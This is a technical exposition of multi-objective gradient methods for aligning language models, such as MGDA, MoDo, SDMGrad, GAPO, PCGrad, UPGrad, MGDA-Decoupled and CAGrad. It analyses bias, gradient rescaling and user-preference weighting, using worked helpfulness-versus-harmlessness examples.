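The Gram matrix is biased because the program multiplies each error by itself. MoDo, the method of Chen and colleagues, avoids this by drawing two independent batches, here labelled a and b. Let Ĝ_a and Ĝ_b be matrices whose columns are the reward gradients from each batch. Since the errors in the two batches are independent, the products in Ĝ_aᵀĜ_b average to the true Gram matrix. The updates are

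λ ← Π( λ − κ (Ĝ_aᵀĜ_b + ζI) λ )

θ ← θ − η Σ λ_i ĝ_i

where ĝ_i is the average of the two batch gradients. In the two-gradient example, the product of the two estimates of g_1 is 9.25, −2.75 or 1.25, and it averages to 1.25, the correct squared length. A single estimate can be negative, which no squared length can be, so MoDo takes a small step on the weights instead of solving for them exactly. The update of θ reuses both batches, but because κ is small, the weights depend only weakly on them.

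With κ = 0, the weights stay fixed and the method trains on a weighted sum. With a large κ, it behaves like MGDA. Chen and colleagues proved that the average of ‖v‖² is of order 1/(ηT) + η + κ + ζ, which falls as 1/√T if η and κ are both of order 1/√T. Their proof assumes smooth losses and bounded gradients but not bounded loss values.

As with exact gradients, training on a fixed weighted sum achieves the same rate. The distance between the expected update and the true MGDA direction is a better measure of what MGDA's weights add. With the step sizes above, the bound on this distance doesn't shrink. For the bound to shrink, the weights have to adapt faster than the model changes, for example with κ of order 1/T^(1/4) and η of order 1/T^(3/4). Then both ‖v‖² and the squared distance fall only as 1/T^(1/4). In an experiment on recognising handwritten digits with three losses, a larger κ brought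 the update closer to the MGDA direction but left the model further from Pareto stationarity.

A second batch doubles the amount of text the language model must generate, but the program can instead split its existing batch in half. Splitting wastes no responses because the update of θ uses both halves, but each half gives a noisier estimate. The halves also need different prompts, because sharing prompts correlates their errors and brings back part of the bias.

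SDMGrad, from Xiao and colleagues, adds a pull towards a fixed weighted sum. Let g_0 = Σ w_i g_i for weights w_i that the developer chooses, and let c set the strength of the pull. The method looks for the λ that minimises ‖Σ λ_i g_i + c g_0‖², and then updates

θ ← θ − η ( Σ λ_i ĝ_i + c ĝ_0 )

This is MGDA when c = 0 and training on the weighted sum when c is very large. The pull has to be strong to reduce the bias much. In the two-gradient example with equal w_i, if the program uses the same sample for the weights and the step on θ, and divides the update by 1 + c, then c = 1 leaves the bias unchanged and c = 3 halves it. SDMGrad therefore also uses independent samples, two for each step on the weights and another for the step on θ.

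Xiao and colleagues assumed smooth losses, bounded gradients, and unbiased estimates with bounded variance. They proved that with one step on the weights per update, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to bring the average of ‖v‖² below ε, but the update may stay a constant distance from the MGDA direction. To bring that distance down to order ε as well, each of the T model updates needs on the order of T² steps on the weights. A run of 1,000 updates would then require on the order of a billion steps on the weights, each with fresh samples, which would be impractical if each sample is a long generated response.

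The table compares the methods, using Chen's rate for growing batches and the figures of Xiao and colleagues for the rest. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Samples for ‖v‖² below ε | Samples if the direction must also be within ε | Extra cost for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing batches | 1/ε² | Not given | Ever more responses per step |
| CR-MOGM | 1/ε² | Not given | Almost none |
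| MoCo | 1/ε² | 1/ε¹⁰ | One stored vector per reward |
| MoDo | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁸ | A split batch or a second one |
| SDMGrad | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ | Two or more extra batches per step |

For ε = 0.1, the sample counts in the middle column range from a million to ten billion. These are upper bounds, so a method may need far fewer in practice.

A small average distance between the update and the MGDA direction may not show that the weights adapt. Chayti and colleagues point out that this distance is at most twice the length of the combined gradient, so the average also shrinks when a run with fixed weights converges. A guarantee for every step would be stronger evidence, but the stochastic bound they cite, by Zhang and colleagues in 2025, needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁷ samples.

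### Which proofs cover reinforcement learning

Most of these theorems are about supervised learning, where examples come from a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the responses, so the distribution of the data changes with θ. Chen states the growing-batch theorem for a fixed dataset, but the main steps of the proof need only a smooth expected loss with a lower bound, and unbiased gradient estimates with bounded variance. The score-function estimator with a leave-one-out baseline is unbiased if every update uses fresh responses. The argument therefore carries over to reinforcement learning with this estimator, provided that the policy's expected rewards are smooth and the variance is bounded.

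MoCo's guarantee doesn't carry over to an ordinary GRPO run, because dividing by each group's standard deviation, clipping, and reusing responses all bias the separate gradients, and adding more prompts to the batch doesn't remove that bias. MoCo+, a faster variant whose proven bound on ‖v‖² shrinks as 1/T^(2/3), compares gradients at two successive parameter settings on the same batch. This is straightforward with a fixed dataset, but a language model's responses come from only one of the two policies, so the other gradient would need to be corrected with importance ratios.

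MoCo's theory allows biased gradient estimates if the bias shrinks as the step sizes do. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* connects this to actor-critic methods, in which a value model (the critic) helps estimate the gradient for the policy (the actor). Early in training, the critic's poor predictions bias the policy gradient, but this bias shrinks as the critic improves, whereas GRPO's biases don't shrink in this way.

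Other results are specific to reinforcement learning. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier actor-critic algorithm based on MGDA that finds a Pareto stationary policy, with a bound on the number of samples that doesn't depend on the number of objectives. *Safe and Balanced* considers dealing with the bias in policy-gradient estimates either by training the critic long enough that the variance of the estimates approaches zero or by averaging the weights as CR-MOGM does. None of these proofs covers a language model trained with several clipped updates per batch.

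Experiments with simulated robots give only weak evidence that the corrections help in reinforcement learning. On ten manipulation tasks, *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* added gradient tracking to CAGrad, a relative of MGDA that keeps the update near the average gradient. The success rate rose from 83% to 86%, but the standard errors were 4.5 and 2.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. SDMGrad reached 84% on the same tasks, with a standard error of 10 points. Xiao and colleagues ran SDMGrad there without the independent samples that their proofs rely on, because drawing two samples would have required running every episode twice.

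## Gradients of unequal size and how they are rescaled

MGDA gives most of the weight to the shortest gradient, even when the gradients are exact. A gradient may be short because its reward is close to its maximum, or because its scores cover a narrow range. Either way, that reward can slow or stop improvement on all the others.

### Why the shortest gradient gets the most weight

To first order, an MGDA step lowers every loss with positive weight by the same amount, η‖v‖². A steep loss falls by that amount even if the update moves mostly across its slope, but a shallow loss falls that far only if the update points almost straight down it. Dividing g_i·v = ‖v‖² by the lengths of both vectors makes this exact. If φ_i is the angle between g_i and v, then

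cos φ_i = ‖v‖ / ‖g_i‖

The longer the gradient, the closer v comes to being perpendicular to it. The weights are proportional to 1/‖g_i‖² when two gradients are perpendicular and to 1/‖g_i‖ when they are exactly opposed, and other conflicting pairs fall in between. So if one of two conflicting gradients is ten times as long as the other, its weight is between a hundredth and a tenth of the other's.

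With the gradients of the worked example, (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−2, 2) for harmlessness, both losses fall by 0.31η. If harmlessness is nearly at its best and its gradient has shrunk to (−0.02, 0.02), harmlessness gets a weight of 0.98 and both losses fall by only 0.00038η. Helpfulness then improves 800 times more slowly, although its own gradient hasn't changed. A higher learning rate recovers only part of the lost speed, because the combined gradient v is almost perpendicular to the helpfulness gradient. Even a step as long as the original one would improve helpfulness only 1/28 as much.

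Li and colleagues list this among MGDA's main disadvantages for language models. They also object to the equal rates, because a reward with much room to improve can rise no faster than one with little room left.

*Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* tested MGDA on small image classifiers trained on 1,024 images, treating the loss on each image as a separate objective, with 32 images per batch. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, MGDA reached a test accuracy of 32.9%, compared with 47.7% for averaging the gradients. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, the accuracies were 41.7% and 69.6%. The paper attributes MGDA's poor results to its sensitivity to small gradients. The effect is probably milder with two or three rewards, because a batch of 32 objectives is likely to contain at least one that is already nearly minimized.

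### Multiplying one reward by ten

Multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change how responses are ranked, but it makes the gradient ten times as long. If the harmlessness gradient in the example becomes (−20, 20), the weights are 0.975 for helpfulness and 0.025 for harmlessness, and v = (0.476, 0.499). Both losses fall by 0.476η in the new units. In its original units, the harmlessness loss falls by only 0.048η, less than a sixth of its decrease before the rescaling.

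Scaling up a reward has the opposite effect in a weighted sum, where a reward multiplied by ten has ten times the influence on the total. With MGDA, a developer who scales up the harmlessness reward to emphasise safety gets slower progress on safety.

The scale of a reward model's scores has little to do with how important that reward is. Reward models are trained so that the difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted odds that people prefer one to the other, so scores tend to spread further when people's choices are easier to predict. In the Mistral experiment, the mean helpfulness score differed by 16.7 points between the two single-reward runs and the mean harmlessness score by 24.8 points, which is a mild imbalance. Combining a reward model with a program that outputs 0 or 1 could produce a much larger one.

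GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes constant factors of this kind, but it also biases the gradients, which can still differ in length.

### GAPO: dividing by a power of the length

*Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) for Pareto-Front Identification* describes MGDA-IV, a variant that rescales the gradients using each loss's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) or an estimate of it. A Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a language model's Hessian is too large to compute in full.

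Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), the method of Li and colleagues, needs only the length of each gradient. It replaces g_i with

g̃_i = g_i / ‖g_i‖^p

and solves the minimum-norm problem for these rescaled gradients. The update vector is v = Σ λ_i g̃_i. With p = 1, every rescaled gradient has length 1. With p = 2, each has the reciprocal of its original length, so the longest gradient becomes the shortest.

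Dividing a gradient by a positive number doesn't change the sign of its inner product with v. A small step against v therefore still lowers every loss, unless the point is Pareto stationary. Li and colleagues also prove how the improvements compare. For two losses with positive weights, as the learning rate approaches zero,

(change in L_i) / (change in L_j) → ‖g_i‖^p / ‖g_j‖^p

The proof uses the fact that the minimum-norm solution v satisfies g̃_i·v = ‖v‖² for every loss with positive weight. Multiplying both sides by ‖g_i‖^p gives g_i·v = ‖g_i‖^p ‖v‖².

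With p = 1, v makes the same angle with every gradient that has positive weight, so each of the corresponding losses falls at the same fraction of its fastest possible rate for a step of that length. With p = 2, each of these losses falls by the same fraction of what a gradient step on that loss alone would achieve.

The table applies this to (1, 0) and (−2, 2). Setting p = 0 gives plain MGDA. The last two columns show the fall in the harmlessness loss divided by the fall in the helpfulness loss, before and after multiplying the harmlessness reward by ten. Both columns measure the losses in their original units.

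| p | Weights | v | Helpfulness loss falls by | Harmlessness loss falls by | Ratio | Ratio after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77, 0.23 | (0.31, 0.46) | 0.31η | 0.31η | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.15η | 0.41η | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.23, 0.77 | (0.04, 0.19) | 0.04η | 0.31η | 8 | 80 |

Multiplying a reward by c multiplies its relative rate by c^(p−1), so the reward's units matter unless p = 1. Setting p = 1 also prevents the stall described above. If the harmlessness gradient shrinks to (−0.02, 0.02), v stays the same and the helpfulness loss still falls by 0.15η.

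A gradient's length is an unreliable sign of how much improvement remains, although Li and colleagues use larger gradients to identify underdeveloped objectives and argue that rescaling directs the update towards them. For example, if a policy with one parameter θ passes a yes-or-no test with probability σ(θ), the slope of its pass rate is 0.25 when it passes half the time, and about 0.01 when it passes either 1% or 99% of the time. A reward that the policy almost never earns can therefore have as short a gradient as one it almost always earns, and with p = 2 both would improve very slowly.

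Rescaling also changes the safe learning rate. For plain MGDA the limit is 2/C, where C bounds how fast the gradients change. For GAPO, substituting g_i·v ≥ ‖g_i‖^p ‖v‖² into the bound for a finite step gives a limit of

2 min_i ‖g_i‖^p / C

With p = 1 and a shortest gradient of length 0.01, the limit on the learning rate is 100 times lower than for plain MGDA. The length of v depends only on the angles between the gradients, so v doesn't shrink to compensate. A developer may therefore need to lower the learning rate as training proceeds. The theorem on improvement rates doesn't cover this because it assumes an infinitely small step.

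When a reward gives little signal, most of its estimated gradient may be sampling noise, and p = 1 scales that noise up to full length. If the estimated gradient is exactly zero, the division is undefined, so the program has to leave that reward out for the batch.

### Two rewards: the bisector and PCGrad

With two rewards and p = 1, the minimum-norm problem always has the same answer. The rescaled gradients have length 1, so if c is the cosine of the angle between them, the two-reward formula gives

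λ = (1 − c) / (2 − 2c) = ½

The only exception is c = 1, when the rescaled gradients are identical and any weights give the same vector. The update is half the sum of two unit vectors, so it bisects the angle between the gradients. In the example, the gradients are 135 degrees apart, and v = (0.146, 0.354) makes an angle of 67.5 degrees with each. No solver is necessary, and the result matches that of P-GAPO, the version for user preferences, when the preferences are equal.

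IMTL-G, a method from *Towards Impartial Multitask Learning* (2021), had already used this equal-angle condition. It combines the gradients so that the result has equal projections onto all of them. With more than two objectives, IMTL-G can differ from GAPO, which requires non-negative weights and may set some of them to zero. According to *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, IMTL-G can raise some losses.

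For p = 2 and two conflicting gradients, GAPO's direction matches that of PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues. PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g_1′ = g_1 − (g_1·g_2 / ‖g_2‖²) g_2

g_2′ = g_2 − (g_1·g_2 / ‖g_1‖²) g_1

Each result is perpendicular to the other original gradient. Adding them and collecting terms, with the entries of the Gram matrix in place of the inner products, gives

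g_1′ + g_2′ = (1 − M_12/M_11) g_1 + (1 − M_12/M_22) g_2

For GAPO with p = 2, the two-reward formula simplifies to

λ = (M_11 − M_12) / (M_11 − 2M_12 + M_22)

This is the weight that plain MGDA would give to the second gradient, so p = 2 swaps MGDA's two weights. Dividing λ by ‖g_1‖² = M_11 gives the coefficient of g_1 in v, which is PCGrad's coefficient divided by M_11 − 2M_12 + M_22 = ‖g_1 − g_2‖². The same holds for g_2, so GAPO's vector is PCGrad's sum divided by ‖g_1 − g_2‖².

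In the example, PCGrad turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5) and (−2, 2) into (0, 2), which add up to (0.5, 2.5). GAPO rescales the gradients to (1, 0) and (−0.25, 0.25) and weights them by 3/13 and 10/13, which gives v = (1/26, 5/26). PCGrad's sum has the same direction as v but is 13 times as long.

The difference in length matters during training. If both gradients shrink to a tenth of their size, PCGrad's vector also shrinks to a tenth, but GAPO's becomes ten times as long. The methods also differ when the gradients don't conflict, because PCGrad then adds them unchanged.

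With three or more rewards, PCGrad adjusts each gradient against the others in random order, and removing one conflict can bring back another. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* shows that PCGrad is guaranteed not to raise any loss only when there are at most two rewards. The paper proposes UPGrad instead, which replaces each gradient with the nearest vector that conflicts with none of the gradients, then averages the results. This requires solving one small quadratic programme per reward, using only the Gram matrix.

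For two conflicting rewards, UPGrad's vector is half of PCGrad's. In the example it is (0.25, 1.25), which lowers the helpfulness loss by 0.25η. This decrease is the same whether the harmlessness gradient is ten times longer or 100 times shorter, so a nearly optimized reward can't stop progress on the other. In the image experiments, UPGrad reached 48.1% on CIFAR-10 and 69.7% on SVHN, slightly above plain averaging. The paper's only other tests of UPGrad used artificial functions.

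### Applying the weights to the original losses

GAPO's theorems apply to v = Σ λ_i g̃_i, which combines the rescaled gradients. The appendix of Li and colleagues prints a different update:

θ ← θ − η ∇( λ_1 L_1 + λ_2 L_2 )

The weights still come from the rescaled problem, but here they multiply the original losses, so the step combines the original gradients. With two rewards and p = 1, both weights are one half, so the method averages the two gradients. For a helpfulness gradient of (1, 0) and a harmlessness gradient of (−2, 2), the average is (−0.5, 1). A step against it raises the helpfulness loss by 0.5η and lowers the harmlessness loss by 3η. With p = 2, the combined gradient is (−17/13, 20/13), and a step against it raises the helpfulness loss by 1.31η.

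Weighting each original loss by λ_i/‖g_i‖^p instead of λ_i removes the mismatch. Vári-Kakas and colleagues use this correction in MGDA-Normalised, their version of GAPO with p = 1.

The printed equation may not match the program that Li and colleagues ran. Neither their paper nor its page in the conference proceedings links to any code, and they don't appear to have released it elsewhere. If they used the printed update, their runs with p = 1 trained on an equally weighted sum of two PPO losses, and rescaling had no effect. Their two settings produced different scores, but either version of the update would explain that.

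Public code for MGDA contains both versions. *nash-mtl*, which Navon and colleagues released with *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022), has an option to divide the gradients by their lengths before solving for the weights. It then multiplies the weights by the number of tasks and applies them to the original losses, so with two tasks it trains on the plain sum. LibMTL, a library of multi-task learning methods, has the same option but combines the rescaled gradients when it works with gradients over the model's parameters. Both programs leave rescaling off by default.

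A developer can check for the problem without reading the solver by multiplying the Gram matrix of the original gradients by the weights that the update actually applies to them. The result contains g_i·v for each loss i, and a negative entry means that the step raises that loss.

### MGDA-Decoupled: dividing by the loss

Vári-Kakas and colleagues object that scaling every gradient to length 1 treats a nearly finished objective like one that has barely improved. Their method, MGDA-Decoupled, divides by the loss instead. It chooses the weights that minimise

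‖ Σ λ_i g_i / L_i ‖

and applies them to the original gradients, so that v = Σ λ_i g_i.

The justification for dividing each gradient by its loss treats L_i/‖g_i‖ as an estimate of the distance to the minimum. If a loss is 2 and its slope is 4, a straight line with that slope would reach zero after a distance of 0.5. When the lowest possible loss is zero, this distance is the length of a Polyak step, a classical choice of step size. An objective estimated to be far from its minimum has a short rescaled gradient g_i/L_i, so MGDA gives it more weight, because the minimum-norm problem gives more weight to short vectors.

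Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested the idea on two losses with two parameters:

L_1 = θ_1² + (θ_2 − 1)²

L_2 = 20 [ exp( (‖θ‖² − 1)² ) − 1 ]

L_1 and L_2 are both zero at (0, 1). L_1 is a simple bowl, while L_2 is a steep valley that follows the unit circle. At the starting point, (0.8, −0.2), the losses are almost equal, at 2.08 and 2.16, but the gradient of L_2 is about eight times as long as that of L_1. The table gives the number of steps each method took to come within 0.01 of the shared minimum.

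| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | 265 |
| MGDA-Normalised | 319 |
| GroupDRO, which raises the weight of whichever loss is higher | 823 |
| Equal weights | 1,201 |
| Plain MGDA | Stalled near the circle |

Plain MGDA stalls because L_2 has zero gradient everywhere on the circle, so every point there is Pareto stationary. MGDA-Decoupled keeps moving because L_2 vanishes faster than its gradient. At a small distance s from the circle, L_2 is proportional to s² and its gradient to s, so the ratio of gradient to loss grows as 1/s. The rescaled gradient of L_2 becomes very long, and nearly all the weight moves to L_1.

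This test suits the method well because both losses reach zero at the same point, as the distance estimate assumes. Helpfulness and harmlessness may have no common optimum. The comparison also covers only one starting point and one learning rate. All runs used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, so the counts partly reflect how each method interacts with Adam.

### Does MGDA-Decoupled lower every loss?

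According to the abstract of Vári-Kakas and colleagues, MGDA-Decoupled finds a shared descent direction. This isn't true in general, as the worked example shows. Let the helpfulness loss be 1 and the harmlessness loss 4, with the usual gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 2). Dividing by the losses gives (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the two-reward formula gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Applied to the original gradients, these produce

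v = 0.4 (1, 0) + 0.6 (−2, 2) = (−0.8, 1.2)

A step against v raises the helpfulness loss by 0.8η and lowers the harmlessness loss by 4η.

The guarantee fails for the same reason as with GAPO's printed update. The program computes the weights from one set of vectors and applies them to another. Applying them to the rescaled gradients would restore the guarantee. Because g_i/L_i is the gradient of log L_i, that version is plain MGDA on the logarithms of the losses, and it lowers every loss with positive weight by the same percentage. In the example it gives (0.1, 0.3), which lowers the losses by 0.1η and 0.4η.

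When the losses are equal, MGDA-Decoupled has the same weights as plain MGDA, and every loss falls. With the gradients in the example, both losses fall only if the harmlessness loss is between about 0.85 and 1.56 times the helpfulness loss. Vári-Kakas and colleagues use direct preference optimisation, in which the policy is identical to the reference policy before the first update, so every objective starts with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The guarantee that every loss falls therefore holds at the start of training but may fail later if the losses become unequal.

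Giving up the guarantee can be reasonable. In the example, the step against (−0.8, 1.2) lowers the total loss by 3.2η, mostly by reducing the larger loss, compared with 0.5η for the version that lowers both losses. But MGDA-Decoupled then works more like a weighted sum with changing weights than like multiple gradient descent. An earlier option in *nash-mtl* to divide by the loss computes the same update, multiplied by the number of tasks.

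### Why dividing by the loss doesn't suit rewards

Vári-Kakas and colleagues attribute much of their method's success to using the same formula for all their losses, so that a higher loss indicates an objective further from convergence. Even with a shared formula, a loss may not be able to reach zero. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair of responses, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.56, not far below the starting value of 0.69.

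Reward losses fit the method less well. They are negative whenever the average reward is positive, as it was for both rewards with the starting model in the Mistral experiment. The two negative signs cancel in the inner product, but the higher score produces the shorter vector. If the gradients were equally long before rescaling, the reward that already scores higher would therefore get more weight, the opposite of the intended effect.

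Losses of opposite sign cause a worse error, because dividing by a negative number reverses the gradient. With losses of 1 and −4 in the example, the rescaled gradients are (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5), which appear to agree. The method then puts all the weight on harmlessness, and the step raises the helpfulness loss by 2η.

The average score of a reward model is arbitrary. Training uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change the weights on the gradients without changing the reward model's preferences or the policy gradient. The loss that GRPO software reports is also a poor divisor, because advantages average zero within each group. Before the first update on a batch, that loss is therefore zero or close to it, however good the responses are.

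Dividing by the distance from the best possible score would avoid the sign problem. If a program scores each response 0 or 1, that distance is one minus the pass rate. A reward model has no known maximum, but a developer could train a separate policy on each reward and use its final score in place of the maximum. By that measure, the starting model in the Mistral experiment was 7.19 points short on helpfulness and 11.27 on harmlessness. Training these policies requires an extra run for every reward, and the harmlessness target would come from a model that refused most prompts.

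## Bringing user preferences and priorities into the update

MGDA's final trade-off depends largely on the starting model, whatever the user prefers. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, with losses L_1 = (θ − 1)² for helpfulness and L_2 = (θ + 1)² for harmlessness. Every θ from −1 to 1 is Pareto optimal, so a run that starts at 0.4 never moves. With small steps, a run that starts at 3 ends at 1, which minimizes the helpfulness loss, and a run that starts at −3 ends at −1, which minimizes the harmlessness loss.

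At θ = 0.4 the gradients are −1.2 and 2.8, so MGDA's weights of 0.7 and 0.3 make them cancel. The gradient of 0.7L_1 + 0.3L_2 is therefore zero, and training on that weighted sum would stop there too. Wherever MGDA stops, Σ λ_i g_i = 0, so the model is a stationary point of the weighted sum with the final λ. But MGDA sets these weights during the run, and the user doesn't choose them. A user who wanted equal weights would have preferred θ = 0. A language model's losses aren't convex, so the stopping point may not even minimise the weighted sum.

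*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that runs of MGDA on two artificial losses ended at different Pareto stationary points depending on where they started. *SURF* (2026) notes that methods of this kind typically return one solution per run, so they don't give a developer a range of trade-offs to choose from.

### How much of the Pareto front a weighted sum can reach

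The usual objection to a fixed weighted sum is that it cannot reach some trade-offs, whatever the weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, explain why geometrically. On a chart of two expected rewards, all models with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. Training pushes this line outwards as far as it can go while still touching the set of attainable points. If the edge of the set has a dent, the line rests on the sides of the dent and never touches the bottom.

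For example, suppose only three policies exist, with helpfulness and harmlessness rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The third is Pareto optimal, but no weights select it, because its weighted average is always 4 and the better of the other two always has at least 5.

However, a language model samples its responses. A policy that behaves like the first one half the time and like the second one otherwise earns (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4) on both rewards. This works in general because expected reward is linear in the response distribution:

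E[ r_i ] = Σ_y π(y|x) r_i(x, y)

If π_a and π_b are two policies, the expected rewards of the mixture tπ_a + (1 − t)π_b are t times those of π_a plus 1 − t times those of π_b, both for a single prompt and averaged over prompts. If a policy can be any distribution over responses, the set of attainable expected rewards is therefore convex, and every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the expected rewards with non-negative weights.

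The result is less obvious when a policy takes many actions in a changing environment, and for more than a decade researchers believed that the attainable sets had irregular shapes. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these sets are convex too, and concluded that weighted sums are not the bottleneck. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) reaches the same conclusion, provided policies may be random. A model that always outputs its most likely token doesn't meet this condition, but over many prompts it can approximate a mixture of policies by favoring helpfulness on some and harmlessness on others.

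So the objection has to rest on what the model can represent and what training can find. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that weighted sums can miss parts of the front when a model has too few parameters to fit all its tasks. It is unclear how far this applies to a language model with billions of parameters. Any distribution over responses can be written as a series of next-token probabilities, so generating one token at a time doesn't rule out mixtures, but a given model may be unable to learn them. Lu, Wang and colleagues point out that rewards depend on the parameters in a highly non-linear way. That makes training harder, but it doesn't by itself make the attainable set non-convex.

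Flat edges are a more definite problem. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the front lies on the boundary of a polytope whose corners are deterministic policies. In the example, the front is the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). A helpfulness weight of 0.51 selects (10, 0), and a weight of 0.49 selects (0, 10). At exactly 0.5, every point on the line has the same total, so training may end at any of them. Lu, Herman and Yu attribute the poor record of weighted sums to this instability and to algorithms that favor deterministic policies. To fix this, they add a strongly concave function of the policy's action probabilities to the reward, which rounds off the corners and edges.

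Chebyshev scalarisation combines the losses by minimising the largest weighted shortfall from the best value of each reward. With equal weights, the largest shortfalls of the three policies above are 10, 10 and 6, so it selects (4, 4) if mixtures are not allowed. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends the method because it can find policies in dents and on flat edges of the Pareto front, and *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* builds an actor-critic method on it.

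### The best policy for given weights

The KL penalty that language-model training already uses has the rounding effect that Lu, Herman and Yu want. For one prompt, the regularised weighted sum is

Σ_y π(y|x) R(x, y) − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ), with R = Σ w_i r_i

*EXACT* (2026) derives its maximum in a few lines. Add a multiplier for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero. The result is that log( π/π_ref ) equals R/β plus a constant that is the same for every response, so

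π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( R(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The maximum is unique because the penalty makes the objective strictly concave.

In the earlier example of a partly dangerous request, the full answer scored 9 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and the partial answer scored 8 and 6. If w is the helpfulness weight, the full answer's weighted reward exceeds the partial answer's by 5w − 4. Without a penalty, the best policy switches from the partial answer to the full one as w passes 0.8. With the penalty, if the reference policy is equally likely to give either answer, the best policy is exp((5w − 4)/β) times as likely to give the full answer as the partial one. As w increases from 0.79 to 0.81, this ratio rises from 0.95 to 1.05 if β = 1, and from 0.37 to 2.7 if β = 0.05, the value that Li and colleagues used.

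A small β therefore makes the optimum very sensitive to the weights in some ranges and almost insensitive in others. If a developer trains models with evenly spaced weights, most of the models may end up nearly alike. *SURF* instead chooses weights that spread the solutions evenly along the front.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses another form of the optimum. If π_i is the best policy for reward i alone, with the same β and reference, then π_w(y|x) is proportional to the product of the π_i(y|x), each raised to the power w_i. A developer can therefore train one model per reward and combine them while generating text, with weights the user sets then. The formula applies to whole responses, and Shi and colleagues approximate it by combining next-token probabilities.

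In principle, a weighted sum of rewards with a KL penalty gives a language model a well-defined target for every set of reward weights. The stronger argument for gradient methods is that a reward may fall for long stretches during training toward that target.

A method can't always follow a user's preference and also guarantee common descent. Once a model is Pareto optimal, moving it towards the user's preferred balance raises at least one loss, so a method that never lets a loss rise has to stop there. The methods below resolve this conflict in different ways.

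### P-GAPO: weighting unit gradients

P-GAPO is the version of GAPO that Li and colleagues designed for users with preferences. It scales each gradient to length 1 and adds the results with the user's weights:

v = Σ w_i g_i / ‖g_i‖

There is no minimum-norm problem to solve. Li and colleagues prove common descent only for GAPO, and the proof doesn't carry over. With two rewards and an angle φ between the gradients,

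g_1·v = ‖g_1‖ (w_1 + w_2 cos φ)

and the same holds for g_2 with the weights exchanged. Both losses fall only if cos φ is greater than minus the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger.

In the worked example, the gradients are (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−2, 2) for harmlessness, and the cosine of the angle φ between them is −0.71. With each gradient scaled to unit length before weighting, both losses fall if the helpfulness weight is between 0.41 and 0.59. Weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness give v = (0.49, 0.21), so a step of size η lowers the helpfulness loss by about 0.49η and raises the harmlessness loss by about 0.55η.

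Uneven weights also don't determine where training converges. If w_1 is larger than w_2, then g_1·v is at least (w_1 − w_2)‖g_1‖, so with exact gradients and small steps the preferred loss keeps falling until its gradient vanishes. In the one-parameter example, helpfulness weights of 0.51 and 0.99 both lead to θ = 1. The weights do affect how fast the model moves along the front, and therefore where it is when a run of fixed length ends. Sampling noise weakens this effect. When a gradient estimate is mostly noise, its length hardly changes as the true gradient shrinks, so P-GAPO acts much like a weighted sum.

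MGDA can incorporate a preference about how fast each loss improves without losing common descent. To do this, it divides each g_i by w_i, solves the minimum-norm problem with the rescaled gradients, and uses them in the update. Every loss with a positive λ_i then falls in proportion to w_i. In the example, with w_i set to 0.7 and 0.3, the losses fall by 0.58η and 0.25η. The run still stops at the first Pareto stationary point it reaches, so this doesn't determine the final balance between the losses either.

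### CAGrad: staying close to the average gradient

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), the method of Liu, Liu and colleagues, starts from the average gradient g_0 and corrects it. It solves

maximise min_i g_i·v subject to ‖v − g_0‖ ≤ c‖g_0‖

The quantity min_i g_i·v is the improvement in whichever loss improves least. MGDA in effect maximises it over a ball around the origin, while CAGrad searches a ball around g_0. The constant c (0 ≤ c < 1) sets the radius of CAGrad's ball.

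As with MGDA, the dual problem has one unknown per reward. For any weights λ, the worst improvement is at most the weighted average g_λ·v, where g_λ = Σ λ_i g_i. Within the ball, this average is largest when v moves from g_0 the full distance in the direction of g_λ:

v = g_0 + c‖g_0‖ g_λ / ‖g_λ‖

The program then chooses λ to make the resulting bound as low as possible, which means minimising

g_λ·g_0 + c‖g_0‖ ‖g_λ‖

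By strong duality, the minimum equals the improvement in the loss that improves most slowly. Every loss therefore falls to first order exactly when the minimum is positive, so solving the program also tests for this without extra computation.

The table shows CAGrad applied to the worked example, where g_0 = (−0.5, 1). For every positive c below 1, the solver puts all the correction weight on helpfulness.

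| c | v | Helpfulness loss | Harmlessness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average gradient) | (−0.50, 1) | +0.50η | −3.00η |
| 0.4 | (−0.05, 1) | +0.05η | −2.11η |
| 0.5 | (0.06, 1) | −0.06η | −1.88η |
| 0.9 | (0.51, 1) | −0.51η | −0.99η |
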